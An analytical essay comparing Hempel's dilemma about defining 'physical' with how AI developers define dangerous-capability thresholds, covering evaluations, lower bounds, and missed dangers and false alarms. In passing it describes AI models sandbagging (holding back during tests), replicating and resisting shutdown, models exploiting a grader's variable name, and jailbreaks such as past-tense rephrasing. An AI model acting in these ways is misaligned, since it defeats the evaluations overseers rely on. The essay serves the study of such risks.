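# Hempel's Dilemma and the Definition of Dangerous AI Capabilities

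## Hempel's dilemma and what a capability threshold is

Hempel's dilemma is an argument in the philosophy of science about the meaning of the word "physical". It is named after Carl Gustav Hempel (1905–1997), who asked which physics people mean when they claim that physics covers everything. Today's physics is unfinished, so a definition based on it will leave things out. A finished physics would leave nothing out, but nobody knows what it will contain.

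Before AI companies release a large model, they have to decide whether it can do anything dangerous enough to call for special precautions, so they write down in advance what counts as dangerous enough. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers can tie it to the tests and threats they know now and risk missing dangers nobody has thought of, or extend it to harms not yet discovered, in which case they may have nothing definite to test for. This resembles Hempel's dilemma, but the comparison is a reconstruction, since Hempel and the philosophers who sharpened his argument were writing about physics. Whether it holds depends on the details of both problems.

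### Which physics?

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, or at least depends on the physical so completely that any possible world physically identical to ours would also be identical to it mentally, biologically and socially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this dependence with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix image may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two images cannot differ in symmetry unless their dots differ somewhere.

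Hempel himself had a narrower target, the claim that every statement means the same as some statement of physics. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists before the Second World War, had championed this linguistic form of physicalism. Hempel discussed it in a long paper in 1969 and again in 1980, in comments on a book by Nelson Goodman. In the 1980 comments he asked the famous question, "the language of what physics is meant?" He ruled out eighteenth-century physics because it had terms like "caloric fluid" (a supposed substance of heat) that rest on assumptions scientists have since dropped. He also ruled out current physics, because it will change too. The thesis seems to need a language fit for a true theory of all physical phenomena, but Hempel found it quite unclear what "physical phenomenon" could mean there.

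In *Hempel's Dilemma*, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar points out that this dilemma is part of a larger one in the 1969 paper. If we turn questions about things into questions about the language we use for them, we face the question of which physics we mean. If we refuse to, Hempel seems to suggest, we have no way to make disputes about physicalism clear.

Few philosophers now hold Neurath's view about language. The argument survived because Geoffrey Hellman and others applied it to the thesis about what exists. Hellman (1985) set out to defend physicalism in *Determination and logical truth*, but still called this "perhaps the most serious objection to all efforts in formulating physicalism". Current physics, Hellman wrote, is surely incomplete in its inventory of what there is and inaccurate in its laws. If physicalists rely on it, there is every reason to think their principles false. If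 they do not, they are relying on a physics "that does not exist", and their principles are hard to interpret. Hellman added that we have no general criterion for a physical object, property or law independent of physical theory. The argument needs this claim, because with such a criterion a physicalist could explain "physical" without choosing any physics.

In *Hempel's Dilemma*, Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) observe that Hempel's 1980 question does not address future physics, and they trace the half of the dilemma that does to a 1990 paper by Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor. But Hellman's 1985 version already contains that half in substance. Crane and Mellor did add a charge of circularity. If "physical" means "whatever future physics covers", we must already know which sciences that physics has to cover, which is what the definition was supposed to tell us.

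### The argument in premises

Stoljar's statement of the dilemma is the most useful one for taking it apart. Slightly reworded, it runs:

- H1: If physical properties are by definition the ones that current physics describes, physicalism is false.
- H2: If physical properties are by definition the ones that an ideal physics describes, we do not know what physicalism means.
- H3: Physical properties are by definition either the ones that current physics describes or the ones that an ideal physics describes.
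- Conclusion: Either physicalism is false or we do not know what it means.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. By H3, at least one of the two definitions holds. If the first holds, then physicalism is false, by H1. If the second holds, then we do not know what physicalism means, by H2. So either physicalism is false or we do not know what it means. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must also reject a premise, and Stoljar rejects H3.

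Stoljar explains why, under H1, a gap in physics would make physicalism false rather than just unfinished. His argument starts from a property, F, that a more complete physics would include but ours does not. By the definition in H1, F is not physical. Physicalists accept some non-physical properties, such as the beauty of Venice, as long as the physical facts determine them. But the properties in our physics don't determine F. Physicalism rules out any such property, so if F exists, physicalism is false.

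For H2, Stoljar imagines that scientific inquiry ends on 5 November 3027. The final theory mentions certain properties, F, G and H, and physicalism is the claim that these properties determine everything else. We can name them without having any idea what they are. If we do not know what a thesis means, we are in no position to believe it, deny it or even judge it likely to be true.

Other writers describe the fault in H2 differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes physicalism on this reading as trivial, since a future physics might contain anything, including mental items. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (Gyenis, 2025) separates two faults that are easy to confuse. Defining "physical" by a future theory leaves its meaning unsettled, though time might settle it. Defining it by an ideal theory, one that by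 definition accounts for all things, makes physicalism a tautology, which no discovery can change.

H3 gets the least defence in the literature. Many people seem to find it obvious, and Stoljar suspects that they confuse it with the truism that a physics is either current or not current. But H3 is a stronger claim, since nineteenth-century physics is not current and we still know what it contains.

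### The dilemma as a boundary question

The physicist Carlo Beenakker (2007) frames the dilemma more practically in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*. He presents Hempel as trying to find the boundary between physics and metaphysics. The dilemma is whether physics is what physicists have discovered so far or what they will eventually discover.

On the first horn, the option of fixing the boundary by what is known now, metaphysics is whatever current physics cannot explain. The boundary is clear, but it will probably turn out to be in the wrong place. According to quantum physics an object can be at two positions at once, and Beenakker asks whether a nineteenth-century scientist should have put that down as magic. On the second horn, which fixes the boundary by what future discovery will show, metaphysics is whatever future physics will be unable to explain. That boundary is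 "so vague that it is not of much use", because nobody can say today what some later Einstein will find. (Beenakker's own answer is to draw the line at what the universe could compute in its lifetime.)

This version is less about truth and meaning than Stoljar's and more about the problem of sorting cases today. One boundary can be applied now but will misplace some cases, while the other would misplace none but cannot be applied. This framing is more natural for someone who must decide this month whether to release a model.

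### From threat model to safeguards

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the whole procedure, which can be followed through the example of a person with some technical training, but no expertise, who wants to make a known biological weapon.

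The procedure begins with a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. Here a novice carries out an attack with a known agent. OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outcome must also be out of reach with existing tools, the harm must be immediate or beyond repair, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant abilities. Dangers that do not meet these conditions can go on a separate research list. Nuclear weapons are on that list, and OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings.

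OpenAI derives the threshold from the threat model. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables the novice to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that the novice must achieve more with the model than with the baseline tools, a difference usually called uplift. A model reaches a second level, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full production of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

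OpenAI then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. It can't ask beginners to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so it relies on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the danger, such as whether the model can troubleshoot the laboratory processes involved. It starts with automated tests, each with a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Slower work can follow, including attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, tests by outside evaluators, and studies in a real laboratory. Many tests in the field are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

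The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Under the framework, the group relies on "holistic judgment" and not on the scores alone, which includes judging how sound the tests were. At the first launch under this version of the framework, OpenAI reported that the group had placed o3 and o4-mini below High in all three tracked areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported a warning from OpenAI's head of safety systems that some of o3's successors would probably reach High in biology.

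The last step is to apply safeguards, which are the reason for having a threshold. A model at High needs them before release. They may include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, restricting access, and protecting the model from theft. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate ones.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework repeats the wording of the novice threshold almost unchanged as "Tier 2", but it sets a far lower bar for severe harm of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

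Some thresholds are less specific than this one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they apply to the model alone or to a person using it, and whether that person is a novice or an expert. This criticism is fair for OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, which covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and does not specify a user. It does not apply to the biology threshold, which is defined partly by who the user is.

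### What "capability" means

All of this assumes we know what it means for a model to be able to do something, which developers mostly leave unexamined. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human abilities to propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to try.

Under their full definition, a model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across a range of X-tasks when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of picking words from the model's predictions, and any software around the model.

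"Trying" here does not imply that a model has a mind. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural check for whether a model is trying to do a task: its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the phrasing does. Suppose a prompt asks a model for 23 plus 34 but also instructs it to output 57 whatever the question. The model's answer of 57 would be correct, but it would still answer 57 if we replaced 23 with 24, so we would conclude that it was following the instruction rather than adding.

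The condition about trying excludes successes that come about for the wrong reason, especially when a model has memorised the answers from its training data. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes, such as when a program that picks words at random occasionally produces a correct answer without knowing any chemistry. For some harmful abilities, though, a developer may worry about even one success, so the reliability required depends on the ability.

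Harding and Sharadin give several reasons against defining a capability as a high score on the right benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions based on one way of testing an ability, and those questions always differ somewhat from what people will ask of the model in use. Most abilities have no benchmark, and some may never have a good one. One of their examples is the synthesis of novel pathogens, where it would be dangerous to train a model that might have the ability. So a benchmark can provide evidence of a capability but cannot define one.

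The analysis also explains why OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer before it reached the user, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the model would keep its general ability, and only the filtered system would lack it. Developers need to know about the model's own ability to decide how good the filter has to be.

The fit is loose in one respect, because the novice threshold concerns what a person can do by using a model. Harding and Sharadin analyse what the model itself can do and leave the other question for another paper.

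### Why a test gives only a lower bound

The definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions. Reliable success under one set therefore shows the ability, provided the success is genuine and not memorised, while failure shows only that the conditions tried did not bring the ability out. Harding and Sharadin compare this to an expert on Ming vases, who may miss a forgery in a badly lit room without having lost the skill of spotting one.

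OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first scored only 5% on one class of flaws, buffer overflows. The paper treats that score as a case of under-elicitation, meaning that the evaluators had not drawn out what the model could do. It adds that scores on other benchmarks often climb steadily while the model stays the same.

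A test score is also a lower bound only on the ability that the test measures, which is a proxy for the capability of concern. A model could do very well on questions about laboratory technique and still be of little use to a novice working in a lab. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2026 framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has.

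The 2024 paper argues that more effort cannot turn the lower bound from testing into anything like an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have got the best out of a model. It grants that for misuse they need to consider only what people could get out of the model, which makes the job more manageable. If skilled testers fail after long effort, a novice will probably fail too, at least until somebody finds a better technique. A misaligned system acting on its own is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no tester found. It might also hold back during the test. Then it would not be trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and its failures would be no evidence of what it can do.

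For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that evaluators put in about as much work as a motivated bad actor would. But there is always another way to improve a model's score, so the proposal gives no clear point at which to stop, and the paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was, most recently with Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

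## Whether the dilemma carries over from physics to dangerous capabilities

Nobody seems to have published an application of Hempel's dilemma to AI capability thresholds, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It keeps the form of Stoljar's version and puts dangerous capabilities where Stoljar has physical properties:

- D1: If dangerous capabilities are by definition the ones that present tests and known threats pick out, the threshold misclassifies some models.
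- D2: If dangerous capabilities are by definition the ones that complete knowledge would show to enable severe harm, nobody can apply the threshold today.
- D3: Dangerous capabilities are by definition either the ones that present tests and known threats pick out or the ones that complete knowledge would show to enable severe harm.
- Conclusion: Either the threshold misclassifies some models or nobody can apply it today.

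This argument is valid too, but its premises differ from Stoljar's in more than their subject.

D1 relies on a standard outside the definition, which is whether somebody could really use the model to cause severe harm. If "dangerous" just means whatever present tests pick out, then a model that no test picks out is not dangerous, and the threshold is not wrong about it. H1 also relies on something beyond the definition, the physicalists' claim that everything depends on the physical. Developers likewise make an additional claim when they treat a model below the threshold as safe to release without stronger safeguards.

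For AI, the outside standard is fairly easy to state. Hellman complained that we have no criterion for the physical that is independent of physical theory, but we can count deaths and dollars without a theory of AI. OpenAI uses different numbers of deaths in its two frameworks, but it chose those numbers and could choose others.

This makes D2 a different kind of problem from H2. Under H2 we do not know what physicalism means, whereas under D2 we know well enough what it would mean for a model to enable a novice to kill thousands of people. There may be a definite boundary between the models that would and those that wouldn't, but we can't tell where it is, because that would take knowledge of every route from a model's abilities to the harm.

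D3 is probably the weakest premise, as H3 is in the original. Stoljar's counterexample to H3 is impetus. Medieval philosophers such as Jean Buridan thought that a thrower gives a stone this power, which keeps the stone moving until air resistance and its weight use the power up. Impetus doesn't exist, so neither current physics nor a true final physics includes it. But it would surely have been a physical property if it had existed, so both definitions of "physical" are wrong. Stoljar argues that no single theory can define the physical, because some other possible physical theory will always describe properties that the chosen one leaves out. We would instead have to say what kind of theory counts as physical, which Stoljar admits is very hard.

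A developer could likewise base a definition on something other than present tests or complete knowledge. The definition could describe a kind of outcome, or compare a model with the tools of some past year, as OpenAI does with 2021. So D3 needs an argument, and a developer with a workable third option does not have to accept the conclusion.

### How far the dilemma reaches

Firt, Hemmo and Shenker give the broadest reason to think that the dilemma applies outside physics. They argue that it arises for any theory that meets two requirements, and that physics is just one such theory.

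One requirement is that the theory explains what we observe by some deeper structure. They illustrate this with a distinction Einstein drew in a 1919 newspaper article. Thermodynamics starts from general facts of experience, such as that nobody ever encounters perpetual motion. The kinetic theory of gases explains the behaviour of heat by hypothesising an underlying movement of molecules. This makes the kinetic theory a deep-structure theory in their sense, while thermodynamics is the standard example of a theory that stays closer to observation.

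The theory must also be open to change, and present science must give some reason to expect that change. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker think this is true of far more theories than people like to admit. Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and later regretted it. Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that a complete theory might arrive by the end of the century, but by 2002 he was glad the search would never end.

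When a theory meets both requirements, its current version is probably wrong somewhere and nobody knows what will replace it. The paper finds the same dilemma in biology and in dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical. The paper adds that even a religious doctrine is open to change if a new prophet may appear with an updated message. It concludes that the dilemma is part of a general scepticism about changeable theories, which we have to live with, and that it gives no reason to prefer physicalism's rivals.

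Hempel's dilemma does not affect every statement. "Heat is caloric" is false, but we know exactly what it means because the theory of caloric is no longer changing. The dilemma does affect "heat is physical", because "physical" stands for whatever physics turns out to contain. There is a close parallel in AI, although Firt, Hemmo and Shenker do not discuss it. "This model passed that test in April" has a definite meaning even if the test later proves worthless. "This model is dangerous" is more like "heat is physical", because its truth depends on what we have yet to learn about how people could cause harm.

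Threat models also seem to meet both requirements. A threat model is a hypothesis about the underlying reasons an ability would lead to deaths, for instance that novices fail because they lack practical advice in the laboratory, not written instructions. Developers may have to revise that hypothesis. They could instead drop the threat model and define danger as a score on a test. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker allow that a "black box" theory, which has no deeper structure, avoids the dilemma, but they think it too poor to be worth examining. A threshold that was only a score would be clear, but it would be poor in the same way, because nobody could explain why a model above it needed safeguards.

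On this account, the dilemma carries over to dangerous capabilities, but also to almost everything else, including a doctor's list of a drug's side effects. We would learn that thresholds are fallible, as all empirical knowledge is, and we would have no special reason to worry about them.

### Buzaglo's two readings

*Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* (Buzaglo 2024) gives a narrower account, arguing that philosophers have used one name for two different arguments.

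The sceptical reading relies on the history of science. Past theories turned out to be false, so present ones probably will too, however good they look. Buzaglo points out that this is hardly a dilemma any more. If scientists eventually discard every theory, they will discard future physics as well, so both horns become the same objection.

The sceptical reading also has a limit, because scientists have repeatedly replaced the hidden entities in their theories without having to withdraw the observation that water boils when heated. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker object to separating observation from theory in this way, at least for the mind, because arguably every statement about what we observe already involves some theory. Buzaglo replies that by that standard nothing would count as an observation. Statements about tables and Higgs bosons may both involve theory, but not to the same degree. Gyenis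 draws the optimistic lesson from the same history that later theories of physics keep the observable distinctions earlier ones made.

The non-sceptical reading relies on particular problems in present physics, such as the conflict between quantum mechanics and general relativity. It has to proceed case by case, because some theories have far fewer problems than others. Buzaglo thinks quantum gravity is more likely to change radically than palaeontology. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used this kind of reasoning to defend physicalism. He argued that brains consist of ordinary matter, and that no revolution in physics will change what we know about ordinary matter in a way that bears on the mind. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker disagree, because in one standard formulation of quantum mechanics the observer's mental state is part of the theory itself.

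The second horn changes too. Physics will probably still contain electrons and magnetic fields, or something close to them, after its next revolution, so we already have a fair idea of what "physical" will mean. For Buzaglo, the real threat is that the new physics might include minds among its basic ingredients. Physicalists say there are no minds at that level, so such a physics would defeat the point of their view. It would not threaten dualists, who accept both the mental and the physical.

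On the non-sceptical reading, then, the dilemma mainly threatens theories that are both volatile (likely to change radically) and exclusionary (claiming that nothing of a certain kind exists). This reading is more useful for thinking about AI than a scepticism that applies to everything, because it lets us ask which claims about a model are at risk.

### What evaluators can observe and what they have to exclude

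A claim that a model can do X is similar to Buzaglo's example of boiling water. Evaluators give the model tasks of a certain sort and watch it succeed. They still have to infer from what *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls performance, which is success on an occasion, to competence, which is having the ability. But this inference is small when the model succeeds often. Evaluators may have to retract the claim if they find that the model had memorised the answers, but not because somebody discovers a new kind of danger.

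A claim that a model has no dangerous capability rules out every ability that could lead to severe harm, including those nobody has thought of, and does so for every way of getting the model to show them. Tests cannot support a claim that broad because they give only a lower bound on what a model can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out even one given harmful capability.

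There are also a great many ways to prompt a model. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 deployed AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that people can get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. These safeguard failures show how much room there is for prompts that no evaluator has tried, though they don't show that the models had abilities nobody knew of.

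AI evaluation also looks volatile. Buzaglo treats conceptual obscurity and disagreement about foundations as signs that a theory is likely to change. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the choice of metrics for AI capabilities and their effects as "immature and fragmented". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says it is hard to determine whether a model has definitely reached a threshold, partly because thresholds may be "fairly abstract".

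Physicists revise their theories, but they assume that the laws they study stay the same. Evaluators must also deal with changes in what they study, because developers release new models and connect old ones to new tools, and attackers learn from each other. A list of dangerous capabilities that was complete in January could therefore be incomplete by June.

So Buzaglo's description is a good fit for the claim that a model has no dangerous capability. But a new route to mass harm could make that claim false, whereas a physics that included minds would make physicalism trivial.

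The more dangers a developer claims to rule out, the more exposed it is to the dilemma. OpenAI could place o3 below High in the three areas it tracks without denying that o3 was dangerous in some other way. But people who see a company release a model without special safeguards may well assume that somebody has looked for other dangers too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with OpenAI's criteria at 0% for identifying unknown risks and found no procedure in it for discovering new areas of risk before release. The framework does mention having human experts try to get dangerous help from a model, but not explicitly as a way to find unknown risks, and it requires these attempts only once a model has passed a threshold.

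### Five untested routes

Small doubts can add up. Suppose a developer has tested every route to severe harm that it considers likely and found them all closed. Five routes remain untested, and each independently has a 2% chance of being open. The probability that all five are closed is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the claim that the model has no dangerous capability has about a 9.6% chance of being false.

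With 20 such routes the chance is 33%, and with 35 the claim is more likely false than true. To be 99% sure about five routes, a developer would have to reduce the chance for each one to about 0.2%.

Real routes would probably not be independent, since a more able model may open several at once. That would lower the figure, but never below 2%, the chance for a single route. If no two routes could be open together, the chance would be 10%, the highest possible with these numbers. So the independence assumption matters less than one might expect, and the figure it gives is near the top of the possible range.

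The number of untested routes is a bigger problem. Nobody has a complete list of them, so any estimate of how many there are will be partly a guess. A developer that had such a list could start testing the routes on it.

None of this affects the positive claims. If the model has reliably solved a certain kind of problem, it can solve that kind of problem, no matter how many routes to harm remain unexplored.

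### A false thesis and a fallible rule

A 9.6% chance of error is too high to justify asserting that a model is harmless. Whether it is too high to justify releasing the model depends on the consequences of being wrong, and here the comparison with physics starts to fail.

Physicalism is a claim about everything, so a single property that the physical facts do not determine is enough to refute it. Stoljar considers whether physicalists can avoid this problem by saying that they believe current physics is complete but admitting that they could be wrong. This admission does not help much, because they probably are wrong. Stoljar replies that there are plenty of reasons to think physics is incomplete. For example, human beings occupy a tiny part of the universe, and evolution did not shape their minds to find a complete theory of it.

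A threshold is a rule for when a developer should act, not a claim of this sort. A minimum driving age is a similar rule. It keeps some careful teenagers off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it, but one reckless adult doesn't refute it. The sensible objections are that it is wrong in too many cases, or that a different rule would be wrong in fewer.

Philosophers have tried to turn physicalism into something like a rule as well. Alyssa Ney proposed treating it as an oath to go "everywhere and only where physics leads" in deciding what exists. An oath cannot be false, so this seems to avoid both horns of the dilemma. Spiegel (2022), in *Why Naturalism cannot (Merely) be an Attitude*, objects that we can always ask why anyone should take the oath. If physicalists say the oath is justified, they have put forward a thesis again, and the dilemma returns. If they refuse to answer, they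 no longer hold physicalism for reasons.

We can fairly ask the same question about thresholds. "Apply stronger safeguards at High" is neither true nor false, but a developer that follows this rule owes people a reason for it, and that reason will be true or false. Physicalists who defend their oath by saying that physics covers everything are wrong if there is a single exception, but a developer needs to show only that its rule makes few enough mistakes, and imposes a small enough burden, to be better than the available alternatives. One missed danger does not refute that claim, though one that kills thousands of people might.

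Costs can be put into the example of the five routes. Suppose that stronger safeguards would block the harm completely. They are then worth having whenever the probability of the harm, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of the safeguards. At 9.6%, the harm has to be only a little more than ten times as costly as the safeguards. If it is a thousand times as costly, the developer should apply them at any probability above 0.1%, which is far below what it can honestly claim for a model with five untested routes. (This treats an open route as if somebody were certain to use it. If the chance of that were one in ten, the developer could tolerate ten times the probability.)

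The same rate of error can also be acceptable for one decision and not for another. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny or whether to pause its development. Many false alarms are acceptable at a threshold for more scrutiny, because each leads only to some extra testing. Far fewer are acceptable at a threshold for pausing development, but a miss there could be much worse.

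D1 is therefore weaker than H1. A threshold based on present knowledge will almost certainly misclassify some models, but this counts against using it only if the mistakes are too many or too serious. Part of the original problem remains, because some of the mistakes will involve dangers nobody knows about, and developers can't estimate with much confidence how many there will be or how serious they will be. They also can't always count on learning from experience. People can change a driving age after looking at a few years of accidents, but OpenAI's framework covers harms that are immediate or irreversible.

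## Thresholds fixed by present tests and known threats

Developers have now applied thresholds based on present tests and known threats to several generations of models, so we can check D1 against their experience. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines its High level in biology by what a novice could do with the model, rather than by a test score. But OpenAI chooses which abilities to look for based on known threats, and relies mostly on present tests to judge whether a model has them. A danger that nobody has described, or that nobody can test for, is therefore unlikely to affect the result.

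### What OpenAI tracks and what it leaves out

OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk most closely are that it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Plausibility and measurability depend partly on how much we know, whereas the other three are features of the harm. A pathway from a model's abilities to thousands of deaths may exist before anyone has traced it, but OpenAI cannot identify it until someone does. Even then, the risk is measurable only if someone can build a test that follows the pathway closely. Nuclear weapons are on OpenAI's research list partly for this reason.

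In April 2025, OpenAI also moved autonomous replication to that list. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources on its own. The previous version of the framework had tracked it under "Model Autonomy", but OpenAI now considered the threat models too immature, though it said the risk might qualify for tracking later. It dropped persuasion from the framework because it thought the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and many of them needed society-wide solutions.

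Being this selective has some merit. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". To track a danger, a safety team has to run tests, compare the results with a threshold and design safeguards against a specific threat, and it can't do any of this for a danger it can't describe.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework now applied only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". He thinks that defending only against moves you can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially against AI systems that act on their own. He also objected that the framework no longer mentioned "Unknown Unknowns", which the earlier version had treated as a category of threat. OpenAI would now revise the framework once an unknown danger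 became known, but Mowshowitz thinks the old category was meant to cover dangers before anyone had identified them.

His example of persuasion is a good one. A very persuasive model might do harm that is gradual and, in theory, reversible, so it would not meet the last criterion. But the model might also have persuaded some of the people who would have to reverse the harm not to act.

It is less clear what a category for unknown dangers achieved in practice. Mowshowitz rated GPT-4 Turbo on the old framework's categories, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). He gave it about 2.2 for Unknown Unknowns, the highest of his five ratings. He offered these figures as rough guesses, and it is hard to think of a test result that would have raised or lowered the Unknown Unknowns rating.

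OpenAI partly answers the objection with its list of five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It commits to developing threat models and tests for them, sharing summaries of its findings where it can, and reviewing the categories periodically. Some of them already affect its plans. Because of long-range autonomy, for instance, a model that reaches High in any tracked area would need a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

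This helps with dangers that people know about but can't yet measure. It does little for the ones Mowshowitz worries about, because someone has to think of a danger before OpenAI can list it.

### How a test score becomes a warning

OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests. When a model reaches one, experts can follow up with slower studies. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High or Critical threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI will therefore probably recheck a false alarm, but it may not recheck a model whose dangerous capabilities the tests missed.

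The scores come mostly from human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives results for four biology tests at the High level. One covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down.

| Test | Indicative score | Basis for the score | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
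|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images (322 questions) | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
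| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it trains its models to avoid some of these questions, and a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This can decide the outcome. On the tacit-knowledge test the adjustment is worth 16 of the 60 questions, and without it Astra would have been 10 questions short. With it, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. (In a danger test, of course, passing is the bad result.)

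These scores measure how well the model answers questions compared with experts, while the threshold concerns how much the model helps a novice, who might not know which questions to ask or might be unable to act on the answers.

Developers also have to choose what score to set as the threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses what appears to be the same virology test but considers a score notable at 22.1% or above, 22.1% being the experts' average. A model that scored 25% would therefore be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's. The difference no longer matters for the newest models, which score more than twice the experts' average.

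### Missed dangers and false alarms

If D1 is right, we should expect mistakes in both directions. A threshold can miss a danger because none of its tests covers it, as may have happened with persuasion. It can also miss one because a model does badly on a test for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI retired two biology tests when it released Astra, and one of them looks like a case of this. Models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and the indicative score was 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, down from 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, set Astra a different task and found that it was the first model to produce designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. The lower test score therefore doesn't establish that Astra was worse with proteins.

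The same test could also have made a model look better than it was. OpenAI did not tell the models that each question had exactly one right answer, but some interim versions worked this out from a variable name that included "single_true". The other retired test asked models to design DNA sequences, which OpenAI graded using another AI system's predictions rather than laboratory results. OpenAI came to worry that a model might raise its score by copying that system's mistakes.

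Anthropic has had similar trouble with a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. The test's automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would never produce a functional virus. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

Anthropic has also made the clearest admission that a threshold would have triggered stricter safeguards too early. Its original 2023 policy required those safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had picked replication partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it no longer believed that this ability,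 at the levels it had first considered, called for the stricter safeguards.

This example calls for a little caution, because Anthropic changed its mind about the threat without pointing to a model that had crossed the old threshold and turned out to be harmless. When OpenAI stopped tracking replication six months later, Mowshowitz thought it was a mistake. He cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were getting close to the ability. People can therefore disagree about whether tracking replication raises a false alarm or dropping it misses a danger, and to settle this we would have to know how dangerous replication is.

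In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations, which are tests fixed before anyone knows how the model will do, explaining that they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". This is more or less what D1 predicts, and Anthropic had been applying the method for a year. It added that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also withdrew some numerical rules, including a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold, because nobody knew how large the buffer should be. Developers would instead have to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

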